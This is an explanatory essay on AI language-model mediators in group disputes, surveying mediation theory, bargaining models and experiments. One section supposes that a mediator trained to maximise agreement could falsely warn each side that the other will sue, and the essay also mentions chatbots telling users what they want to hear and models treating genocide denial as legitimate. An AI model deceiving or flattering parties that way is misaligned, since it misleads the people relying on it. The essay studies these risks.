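# Can AI mediators calm disputes between groups, or do they escalate them?

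## What a mediator does, and where AI comes in

An AI mediator is a computer system that works between the parties to a dispute and serves all of them. Today it is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It may record each party's account, pass on or reword messages, draft a statement that all parties could endorse, or propose terms. In several experiments, such systems have made exchanges calmer, slightly improved people's attitudes toward the other side, or produced texts that more participants could accept. Nobody has yet shown that an AI mediator ended or prevented a serious conflict between groups. The same technology can also worsen a dispute, for instance when a chatbot tells aggrieved users what they want to hear, or when someone uses AI to forge a recording of the other side's leader.

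### Disputes between groups

A dispute begins when one side makes a claim or complaint and the other rejects it. In a dispute between groups, people quarrel as members of a group, such as a nation, an ethnic community, a party or a profession. Suppose a town wants to close its high street to cars, which residents support and shopkeepers oppose. One resident and one shopkeeper could settle the matter between themselves, and their agreement would hold because each speaks only for one person.

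Mediation is harder between groups. The head of the shopkeepers' association answers to its members, who can reject the deal or remove the head. The members also disagree among themselves (the café owner may like the idea of tables in the street), so what the shopkeepers want depends partly on who is speaking for them. Most people on either side never sit down with anyone from the other. They know their opponents from rumour, the local paper and the loudest people at meetings.

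Libya is a current example of large-scale mediation. According to the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, DPPA (2026), an agreement signed on 30 August opened a path to presidential and legislative elections within 24 months. The High Council of State, a political chamber in Tripoli, rejected it. By October the UN's envoy, Hanna Tetteh, was raising concerns about the signed agreement with the Security Council. An experiment in which two strangers talk in a chat window leaves out this kind of political opposition and the diplomacy that continues after a signing.

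A conflict spiral is a sequence in which each side answers perceived hostility with more hostility, leaving both worse off. Game theorists have formal models of the process. Hale and Gratch (2026) staged an everyday version in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. A buyer believes that an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each posts a bad review of the other. In one transcript, with a human mediator in the chat throughout, the two had already agreed that the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund. Then the buyer refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller said this was not a customer worth negotiating with, the buyer walked away, and neither side got anything.

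A misperception is a false belief about the other side's aims, strength, views or feelings. The shopkeepers may be sure that the residents would be glad to see the small shops go, when most residents moved to the area because of them. Misperceptions can drive a spiral, but one can also happen when people read each other correctly and want incompatible things. AI gives people another way to create false beliefs on purpose. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council about this in November, saying that parties without a shared picture of reality cannot make peace.

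A meta-perception is what members of one group believe the other group thinks of *them*, such as the shopkeepers' assumption that the residents regard them as greedy. The belief may be accurate, but if it is wrong, it is also a misperception. This kind of misperception is hard to correct because a shopkeeper who expects contempt has little reason to turn up and hear otherwise.

### Passing messages, finding formulas, applying pressure

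An arbitrator issues a verdict that the parties have promised in advance to accept, but parties to a mediation make no such promise and can walk out at any time. "Good offices" means helping adversaries communicate, and conciliation means trying to change how they see each other. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, include both in a mediator's work, but add that mediators also suggest compromises and bargain with the parties directly. They draw on eight commissioned case studies, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and Algerian mediation between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981. From these they derive three roles for mediators, which most later writing on the subject still uses.

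As a *communicator*, the mediator passes information between the sides. Enemies are often afraid to contact each other, and a side that would look weak offering a concession directly can offer it through a third party without losing face. Zartman and Touval compare the mediator in this role to a telephone wire, but add that wording and tact matter as much as accuracy, though they must not damage it. A language model is appealing here because rewording is what it does best, but this is also a danger because any rewording can change the meaning.

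As a *formulator*, the mediator invents a solution that the parties cannot think of, or cannot be seen to think of, because of what they have already said in public. In the talks over white-ruled Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the British foreign secretary Lord Carrington put across the idea that one agreement could include both the constitution one side demanded and the free and fair election the other demanded. The Tehran hostage crisis became solvable once the American hostages had served their purpose in Iran's domestic politics and Iran could exchange them for its frozen assets in American banks.

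As a *manipulator*, the mediator applies pressure or hands out rewards. Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, offered economic aid to the white Rhodesian settlers. The Organization of American States and the regional development bank told quarrelling Latin American governments that they would get no development money until they settled. The Soviet Union, India's friend, threatened to give it less support in the Security Council.

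A language model can do much of the communicator's and the formulator's work, but it has no aid to offer, no vote in the Security Council and no army, so any pressure behind it would have to come from the government, company or organisation that runs it. Zartman and Touval call leverage the ticket to mediation because parties accept a third party they think can move the other side. On that view, a mediator without leverage may never be accepted. But they also conclude from their cases that most leverage comes from the parties' own need for a way out, that rewards help mainly when talks get stuck, and that the mediator's main task is persuasion. Eight cases from the Cold War are thin support for a general rule. If it holds, though, an AI mediator has its best chance where both sides already want to stop but cannot find the words or the terms, and a poor chance where at least one side still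 expects to win.

### Who the system works for

News of "AI in peace talks" can refer to very different arrangements, and people tend to cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

The jersey experiment used an AI mediator in the strict sense, a model that read the whole exchange and could step in after any message. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) also tested one, a system that talks privately with each party before the parties meet, and compared it with a human mediator on a conflict between roommates. The Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements for people who disagree about a political question, is the best-known example with more than two participants.

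More often, AI does background work for a human mediator, who stays between the parties. Williams (2026), in *How AI Is Changing War and Peace*, lists forecasting crises, planning scenarios, helping with consultations during peace negotiations and monitoring ceasefires. *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), a newsletter from the Open Knowledge Foundation, announces a course for conflict mediators. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses AI to explore how the war in Ukraine might end, starting from an estimate that 60 percent of wars conclude in some form of compromise. A professional has a chance to catch such a tool's mistakes before the parties see them, whereas an AI mediator's mistakes may go straight into the conversation.

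An AI adviser serves only one party, so it isn't a mediator, even when it works on a peace agreement. Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, described such an adviser at a conference in Moscow in November 2026. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди з Україною* (2026), reports that Dmitriev uses AI to analyse draft peace agreements with Ukraine, and that one can ask it how to make an agreement better reflect the Russian position. He did not name the models. This use of AI is not improper, since negotiators have always had lawyers and speechwriters to do the same job.

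Finally, an AI stand-in speaks as, or on behalf of, a member of the other group. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) gave a conversational agent records of one group's discussions and had it present that group's views while members of another group talked among themselves. This is convenient because nobody from the absent group has to be in the room, but it also means that nobody from that group is there to object to how the agent portrays them.

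These differences change what counts as success. An adviser does well if it wins its client a larger share, but a mediator that used the same skill for one party would betray the other. A stand-in may leave people better disposed to their opponents, but that is no reason to think a model can write a ceasefire clause. The roles overlap in practice. *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) distinguishes mediating services from the people who provide them, and points out that a member of one of the adversaries may also provide them. By that reasoning, an adviser that talks its client out of a reckless demand has done a little of a mediator's work. But it still answers to the client, so the other side would be unwise to treat it as neutral.

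### Calm, warmth, signatures and peace

Researchers and reporters say "it worked" to describe at least four different results: a calmer tone, warmer attitudes, a signed agreement and lasting peace. One can easily occur without the others.

Hale and Gratch measured tone and agreement in the same disputes. After the AI mediator stepped in, negative emotion in the human sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one. The novice human mediators produced no significant drop. Yet 47 percent of the disputes with the AI mediator still ended in a walkout without a deal, compared with 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one. With 164 disputes in all, differences of that size could easily be chance.

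Attitudes are what people think and feel about the other group after the conversation, and researchers usually measure them by questionnaire. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Participants who talked with GroupEnvoy shifted their attitudes, but on most measures so did participants who only read the same material as a document, so the agent does not account for the whole change. Interviews suggested that people who had talked with the agent thought more about how the other group saw them. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 Americans who practised political argument, found that AI dialogue partners had no general advantage over the conditions without AI in producing favourable views of the other group. The effects varied with the design of the dialogue.

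A signed agreement commits its parties to something, unlike a common-ground statement from a discussion group. The parties can reach one without becoming friendlier. The United States and Iran reached their deal over the hostages in January 1981 with Algeria as the intermediary, but the two governments did not reconcile.

A signed agreement does not bring peace by itself. In 1975 Algeria brokered a settlement in which Iraq accepted the river boundary that Iran wanted and Iran dropped its support for Kurdish separatists in Iraq. Zartman and Touval treat the settlement as a success, which it was at the time, but the two countries were at war five years later. The same authors report that the agreement on Namibia that five Western states negotiated in the late 1970s fell apart as soon as the parties had made it. DPPA reports that a UN official told the Security Council in October 2026, a year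 after the ceasefire in Gaza, that the situation there was extremely fragile and that military operations were continuing.

So a result about tone is evidence only about tone. A calmer tone might lead to the other outcomes, and there are decent reasons to think that angry people bargain badly, but researchers have to show each further step separately. Showing that peace lasts takes years of observation, far longer than any of the AI experiments described here ran.

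### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats distinguish two settings for mediation. Track 1 is official, with governments or armed groups sending representatives who can make commitments on their behalf. Track 2 is unofficial and brings together academics, retired officials, religious leaders or ordinary citizens, who cannot make commitments for anyone else but can say things that an official cannot. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms in 1981.

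Track 2 talks can help bring about track 1 talks. In 1993, during the civil war in Tajikistan, people from the warring factions began a series of unofficial meetings, which Russians and Americans took turns chairing. The participants issued their first joint memorandum in March 1994, and official negotiations opened the next month. The timing suggests that the meetings may have helped, although a war creates many other reasons to negotiate.

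Most of what AI mediators have done so far looks more like track 2 than track 1, because the participants can't commit anyone to an agreement. It is also much milder than track 2, since the participants are volunteers rather than people from the factions. Mistakes do the most harm in track 1. Arcia (2026), in *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*, reports Guterres's view that technology can support dialogue and mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which they depend, and that one manipulated voice message or video could derail a peace process. The first claim is a judgement that experiments could test.

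On either track, the work has a rough order. The first step is to find out whether misperception drives the dispute at all, because correcting beliefs will not help people who understand each other perfectly and want the same land. Next, the parties need to settle who controls the mediator and how neutral it has to be, or they will not talk to it. The mediator can then hear each side in private, correct what each believes about the other, and reword messages or guide conversations between members. The next step is drafting a statement that both sides can accept, followed by the harder bargaining, where negotiators need calming and somebody has to propose terms. In a crisis between states, all of these tasks have to be done in days or hours, with weapons at hand. The last task, checking whether the mediation is calming the dispute or escalating it, has to begin before the first message goes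 out, because it requires a record of how things stood beforehand.

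## Judging whether misperception drives the dispute

Suppose the residents who want a car-free high street offer to let cars in on Saturdays. If the shopkeepers oppose the plan because they think the residents want them gone, the offer is evidence against that belief, and the quarrel may ease. If the shopkeepers understand the residents well enough and just want the plan dropped, they may conclude that pressure works and press harder. A mediator, human or AI, who recommends the Saturday offer to calm the dispute is assuming that the shopkeepers have misread the residents.

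### Spirals and deterrence

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes both cases for states. In the *spiral model*, two states could bridge their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep itself safe, the threats confirm the other's fears, and neither puts much effort into an agreement. In the *deterrence model*, one state wants gains at the others' expense and underestimates their willingness to fight. Offering compromises makes this worse, because the aggressor takes them as a sign of weakness.

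*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching memo from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares how states respond to punishment and concessions under the two models. In the spiral model, punishing a frightened state makes it more frightened or angrier, widens its aims and makes it more willing to use force. The punisher concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it, when conciliation would have worked better. In the deterrence model, an aggressor that receives a concession attributes it to its own threats and makes new demands. It also stops believing the other side's warnings, so it ignores a genuine one and ends up in a war.

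Both models contain a misperception, but the two misperceptions need opposite corrections. Frightened states need to hear that the other side is less hostile than they think, while an aggressor needs to hear that the other side will fight. A mediator that equates correcting misperceptions with making people think better of each other can correct only the first.

There is some reason to suspect a spiral first. Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume everybody else knows it too. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. China intervened, and American leaders attributed this to unremitting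 hostility. Threats are also easier to notice than restraint. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in Washington. However, Jervis bases his judgement on chosen cases, and he points out that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately friendly states see each other.

Rising hostility doesn't settle whether misperception drives a dispute either. The United States and Japan answered each other's moves with harsher ones throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis concludes that this escalation, though it looks like a spiral and both sides misread a lot, mostly revealed a conflict of aims that already existed. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than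 let Japan dominate it. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War in the eighteenth century. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France blundered into a war nobody wanted over something trivial, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that they were fighting over mastery of North America from the start.

### Why sides that understand each other still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) begins by asking why wars happen at all. War harms both sides, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division it ends in. In his example, two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

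More generally, let *p* be the chance that side A wins a war, and let *a* and *b* be the losses A and B would suffer from fighting, as shares of the value of the thing in dispute. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. Fearon asks why rational leaders would miss a deal in that range. His answers matter for mediation because information helps with only some of the causes he identifies.

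Each side has **private information** about its own strength and resolve, and **reasons to bluff** about it. If both people in the example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating, so each discounts what the other says. Fearon shows that in a simple bargaining model, announcements that require no sacrifice don't lower the risk of war at all.

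In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Sharing what it knew might have persuaded Russia to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia had no reason to believe mere claims, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

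Better information can in principle resolve this kind of dispute, since the range of acceptable deals reappears once both sides know the true odds. That information is hard to get, though, because a party that bluffs its enemy has the same reason to bluff a mediator who might pass the bluff on. Jervis cites a historian's view that British ministers in the Eastern crisis of the 1870s would have lost their fear of Russia if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador. But if Russia had known the British were reading the telegrams, it could have written them to deceive, so they would not have been reliable evidence of its intentions.

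An AI mediator may have an easier job when the sides disagree even though neither is keeping secrets. Wars are complicated, and two competent staffs can draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon doesn't consider this fully rational, but he suspects it may explain more disagreements about strength than secret capabilities do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the opponent stood firm. A forecast based on public facts and given to both sides could narrow their disagreement if the leaders believed it.

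In a **commitment problem**, each side knows exactly what the other wants, but at least one would have a reason to break the deal later. If whoever attacked first in the $100 example had an 80 percent chance of winning, a surprise attack would be worth $60. Each person would then need at least $60 not to attack, but there is only $100 to divide. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages this large are rare and that smaller ones mostly narrow the range of workable deals.

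Shifts in power cause the same problem more often. A declining state may fight now because it expects a worse peace later, and the rising state cannot commit to limiting its demands once it is strong. Ceding land can have the same effect. The Winter War followed Finland's refusal in 1939 to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

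Better information cannot fix this, because Fearon's argument already assumes that nobody is hiding anything. The parties need something that changes what they will want to do later, such as an outside guarantor or a transfer of some of the rising side's new strength. Monitoring helps if somebody will act on a violation. An AI mediator can propose such terms but cannot enforce them.

Some disputes are over **indivisible goods**, which seem impossible to share, like the Spanish throne, the immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds indivisibility the weakest of his explanations because the parties can usually pay compensation, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to hand out construction contracts. Domestic politics often rules such solutions out. In 1870, for example, nobody could have persuaded the Spanish to accept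 alternating kings. Learning more about the other side does little to settle these disputes. A mediator can help more as a formulator, provided that the leaders can defend the proposed division to their own people.

### A spiral in numbers

A toy model shows how much correcting misperception could achieve. Two sides take turns responding to each other's hostility. Each side perceives (1 + *m*) times the other's actual hostility, where *m* measures how much it exaggerates, and responds with *r* times what it perceives, where *r* measures how hard it hits back. Each turn therefore multiplies hostility by *r*(1 + *m*), so hostility grows whenever that product is above 1.

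| Hitting back (*r*) | Exaggeration (*m*) | Change per round | Hostility after ten rounds, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | +12% | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −12% | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | +28% | 11.8 |
| 1.1 | 0 | +10% | 2.6 |

In the top row, each side overestimates the hostility it receives by 40 percent, and hostility triples even though each side returns only 80 percent of what it perceives. A mediator that cuts the overestimate to 10 percent reduces hostility to about 28 percent of its starting level. One that raises it to 60 percent, for example by rewording messages clumsily or agreeing with each side's worst suspicions, makes hostility grow almost twelvefold.

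The mediator doesn't need to remove every misperception. With *r* at 0.8, hostility falls as long as both sides exaggerate by less than 25 percent. The mediator may not even need to reach both sides. If one side sees accurately while the other still exaggerates by 40 percent, every two rounds multiply hostility by 0.8 × 1.12, or about 0.9, so after ten rounds it has fallen to 58 percent of its starting level.

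In the bottom row, people see each other with perfect accuracy, but hostility still grows because they retaliate more harshly than they were treated. They need a reason to retaliate less, which correcting misperceptions won't give them.

This equation is an illustration with made-up values of *r* and *m*, not a model fitted to a real dispute. It also builds in the spiral model's answer to the main question, because a milder act always draws a milder reply. It therefore can't represent an aggressor who answers mildness with a bigger demand. It also leaves out what the parties are fighting over, so it can't show whether a dispute over land would end once tempers cooled.

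### What breaks a spiral

A frightened side learns little from a promise of peaceful intentions, since an aggressor would make the same promise. Kydd (2000) argues that actions can reassure where words can't if they are *costly signals*, steps that a trustworthy side will risk and an untrustworthy one won't. This works if trustworthy actors will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. His historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who at the end of the Cold War withdrew from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which an expansionist Soviet leader would have wanted to keep. But the Soviet economy was also in trouble, so the signal's effect can't be isolated in this case.

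A laboratory version of Kydd's theory shows that the size of the step matters. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) paired 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a two-round game. "Benign" players earned $1 in the second round if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents if both refused, and nothing if they cooperated alone. With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate only when the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. "Hostile" players had the top two payoffs swapped, so they earned the most by exploiting a cooperative partner. Players didn't know their partner's type. The experimenters varied the first round's stakes from one-fifth to twice those of the second round.

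A player can learn something from a partner's cooperation in the first round when the stakes of that round are moderate. If the stakes are very low, a hostile player loses little by faking friendliness, and if they are too high, a benign player won't risk cooperating. The players behaved roughly this way. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, and pairs of benign players did best at moderate stakes.

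But reassurance worked much less well than Kydd's theory predicted. Kydd had argued that two benign sides can always find a signal that will reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at middling stakes. If students playing for a dollar are this hard to reassure, one goodwill gesture is unlikely to be enough between groups with a history of violence.

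Sometimes a group never learns that its opponent took a peaceful gesture as hostile. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish this problem from doubting what an opponent wants and from misreading what it did. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the trip fitted the existing arrangement, while China took it as a serious escalation. In their model of repeated encounters, the two sides eventually return to cooperation if both can see that a peaceful act came across as hostile, but a single mistake can trap them in conflict permanently if only the receiver knows how the act looked.

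Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this result to argue against Kydd's view that tragic spirals between security seekers make up only a small share of conflicts. The result is theoretical, not based on a count of real wars. It does suggest that a mediator could help modestly by telling each side how its last move looked to the other. Experiments on correcting what groups believe about each other can test whether hearing this changes people's beliefs.

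In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a routine for adversaries already trading threats. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, says what small concession it will make, makes it, and invites the other side to respond. If the other side makes a concession in return, the first side makes another, perhaps larger one. It also keeps the means to retaliate, and if the other side exploits it, it retaliates in proportion. A psychology textbook from Macmillan explains that people need such a routine because judgements grow more rigid and communication gets harder as a conflict intensifies, so the two sides are least likely to understand each other when it would help most.

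Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested GRIT in 30 trials of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each faced one of four programmed strategies. GRIT produced more cooperation than silent tit-for-tat, a strategy that made deceptive announcements, and one that cooperated half the time. It worked on groups as well as individuals, although earlier research had found groups less conciliatory. The advantage disappeared near the end, when all four strategies had switched to steady, unannounced cooperation. GRIT may therefore speed up cooperation more than it changes the final level, at least when the partner eventually cooperates anyway. The players also had no prior grievances.

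### Sorting a real dispute

These models and experiments suggest some questions to ask before choosing a remedy:

- If each side could read the other's private papers, would they still disagree about something they would fight for?
- Does anybody gain from the false belief? People give up an honest mistake more easily than a useful one.
- Would both still keep the deal after one of them had grown stronger, or had taken over the land that the deal gives it?
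- Does the side making demands believe that they are legitimate? The MIT memo suggests that conciliation is riskier with a side that knows it is overreaching.
- How costly is it to build up the means of coercion? Benard, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior*, argues from two experiments that aggression deters people when this is expensive and fails to deter aggressive partners when it is cheap.
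- What does each side do after a small concession that it could exploit?

It is hard to judge whether misperception drove the crisis of July 1914. After the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia with German support, Russia backed Serbia, and within weeks most of Europe was at war. One school of historians holds that leaders sleepwalked into a war none of them wanted, while another, following Fritz Fischer, holds that Germany wanted it.

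The governments would still have quarrelled in July 1914 if they had read each other's papers, because Germany had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia and Russia was not prepared to accept them. Jervis suspects that Germany would have gone to war even if it had known that it would face Russia, France and Britain together. He also thinks that the leaders would have made concessions if they had known that the fighting would last four years. If he is right, the most important misperception was about how long the war would last, and a mediator who spent July improving the governments' opinions of each other would not have corrected it.

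Some of the false beliefs were also useful to one side. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Berlin already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. According to Fearon, this may be why Britain's foreign secretary saw no need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder. A mediator who relied on Berlin's replies would have helped to hide the danger.

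A lasting deal was also hard to find. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, and Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The question about legitimacy, however, points toward misperception. The MIT memo uses the Kaiser's Germany as its model of an aggressor that forgets its own aggression, and suggests that conciliation may be safer than firmness with such a state. The last question on the list can't be answered because the crisis moved too fast for a series of small concessions.

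July 1914 therefore involved large misperceptions but was not a clear case of the spiral model, and better information about the other side's intentions would probably not have been enough to prevent the war. Jervis doubts that anyone can always establish a state's intentions, even afterwards with all the records open. He advises choosing policies that won't fail disastrously if the guess about intentions is wrong, which means combining firmness with reassurance. A mediator that can't tell which kind of dispute it faces can follow the same advice by first proposing small, reversible concessions that are easy to check.

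## Choosing who controls the mediator and how neutral it must be

The residents may not listen to a mediator that proposes allowing cars on Saturdays if they suspect it works for the shopkeepers. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether a mediator should therefore have no stake in the dispute. Their disagreement matters for AI because whoever builds an AI mediator has to specify what it should aim for.

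### The trouble with wanting only peace

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) compares two warnings. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, Russian envoys told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Haig was telling the truth, but he admitted sympathizing with the British, whereas the warning to Milosevic came from a friend of Serbia.

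Kydd's explanation starts from Fearon's problem of private information. One side already holds what it wants, as Argentina held the Falklands, and doesn't know whether its opponent will fight. If it knew, it would concede just enough to avoid war with an opponent who was ready to fight, and nothing to one who wasn't.

A mediator has some evidence, possibly wrong, about whether one side will fight. The other side offers more if the mediator says "they will fight" and less if the mediator says "they won't", and a lower offer makes war more likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war should therefore say "they will fight" whatever the evidence suggests. The other side can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

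A mediator can be strongly tempted to lie. In the example behind Kydd's diagrams, the opponent is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to fight, and the mediator's clue about which is true is right 60 percent of the time. Suppose the clue points to an opponent who won't fight. If the listener trusts the mediator, the chance of war in Kydd's model is 20 percent after an honest report and about 3 percent after a false warning that the opponent will fight.

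A mediator that shares the listener's interests also dislikes needless concessions and would tell the listener if the opponent looked weak, so its warnings are credible. But a slight bias isn't enough. With the same numbers, and if war would hurt the mediator as much as the listener, the mediator has to care about the terms at least 78 percent as much as the listener does. Above about 138 percent, it loses credibility again because it would urge firmness even where the listener, knowing the same facts, would rather concede.

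The argument's logic is stronger than the two cases used to support it. Milosevic had been through weeks of bombing, which Galtieri had not, and Kydd cites a scholar who doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side by then. The argument also covers only one of a mediator's jobs, warning one side about the other's resolve, so it doesn't show that a mediator needs to be biased to reword an insult or draft a joint statement.

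### No stake, or a stake in both sides

In Kydd's model, the mediator speaks once and has no later dealings with the parties. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) describes Kydd's later work on trust, which points to reputation and repeated dealings as other reasons why impartial mediators may succeed. A mediator who wants the parties' trust next year has a reason not to lie to them today. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, that mediators from democracies risk more by deceiving, since their press is more likely to expose it.

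Rauchhaus also questions what "neutral" means. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care which settlement the parties reach. Rauchhaus adds a mediator whose preferred settlement lies between the two under discussion, which is closer to what most people mean by impartial. Impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones in both his model and his analysis of past disputes.

Research on civil wars doesn't settle how neutral a mediator should be. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, reports that Svensson found in 2007 that mediators leaning towards the government made an agreement more likely, while those leaning towards the rebels had no effect. Beber concluded in 2012 that biased mediators should be worse at conveying information than impartial ones. Savun argued in 2008 that a mediator's relative closeness to the two sides matters more than its closeness to either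 one.

Mediators tend to get the disputes that the parties couldn't settle alone, so a poor record in these studies may reflect hard cases. Researchers also have to infer a mediator's bias from things like aid, public statements and past relations, which may be a poor guide to what the mediator wants.

Menninga's own result suggests an alternative to choosing between bias and neutrality. In civil war mediation between 1989 and 2005, teams with one mediator leaning towards each side were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. The effect on whether the violence stopped was less straightforward. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, similarly reports that organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed out.

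Menninga thinks balanced mediation teams work because each side has an ally on the team, which eases the commitment problem. A language model can favour one side in what it writes, but it can't act as that side's ally after an agreement is signed.

Bias can also affect the terms of a settlement. In the model from *Biased Mediation*, parties accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too strong. That mediator then promotes peace as effectively as an unbiased one, but steers a larger share to the side it favours. The shopkeepers might reasonably refuse that trade-off.

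### A model told to maximise agreement

An AI mediator whose operator trains it to maximise agreement looks a lot like Kydd's mediator who wants only peace. It could produce more deals by telling the shopkeepers that the residents will go to court, and telling the residents the same about the shopkeepers, whether or not either claim is true. Training that rewards signed deals favours whatever wording produces them, even if the system has nothing like a plan to deceive. Kydd's argument doesn't show that current models bluff in this way, but parties who know the mediator's objective have good reason to discount its warnings.

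Operators could reward a mediator for accurate forecasts. They could record each forecast ("they will sue if you refuse"), check it against what happened and publish the results. A system that handled thousands of small disputes could build a track record faster than any diplomat, although a good record on refund and parking disputes might not show how accurate it would be in a civil war.

Software might also be able to let talks fail even when it has enough information to save them. Kydd considers this unrealistic in diplomacy because a human mediator who wanted peace would step in. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people with private information, the "mediator" is a fixed procedure that takes in each side's confidential report and issues recommendations. To encourage honest reports, the procedure must sometimes let talks fail. Otherwise each side could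 exaggerate its resolve and win a concession without risk.

A program could follow the rule consistently, but a language model is poorly suited to this because its answers can vary with the wording of a question. A town council also seems unlikely to pay for a mediator that deliberately wrecks some of its deals.

A more practical version would give each side its own AI adviser alongside a shared mediator. Kydd concedes that the mediator in his model may look more like an adviser, and an adviser can more easily convince its client that the other side means what it says. This idea extrapolates from human teams, and it would take some care to keep the two sides equal. Advisers that run on one company's model may share its slant, while advisers that run on different models may not argue equally well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla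 and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Different answers in different languages

A mediator can favour one side without anyone intending it. In an early demonstration, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked about Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic, and about Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish. The estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but two parties who each consult a chatbot in their own language could still enter mediation with different facts.

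Ram's *The Bias in the Machine* compared three major chatbots' answers to questions about the Israel–Gaza conflict, asked in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Israel and Lebanon, and in English from the UK. The answers differed in the facts they presented, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. The chatbots also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions were spreading contested or misleading claims. This reliance would be a particular problem in talks between a government and a rebel movement, because only the government has state institutions to cite.

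Slant also appears within a single language. Salnikov and colleagues (2025), cited in Kryshtal's *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), tested models on 109 historical events from 55 international conflicts and found a systematic Western slant. Kryshtal ran nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI through 90 conversations each, all in English, about conflicts in places such as Myanmar, Ukraine and the Balkans. A conversation failed if the model did something seriously harmful, such as treating genocide denial as a legitimate view or adopting the assumptions behind an ethnic slur.

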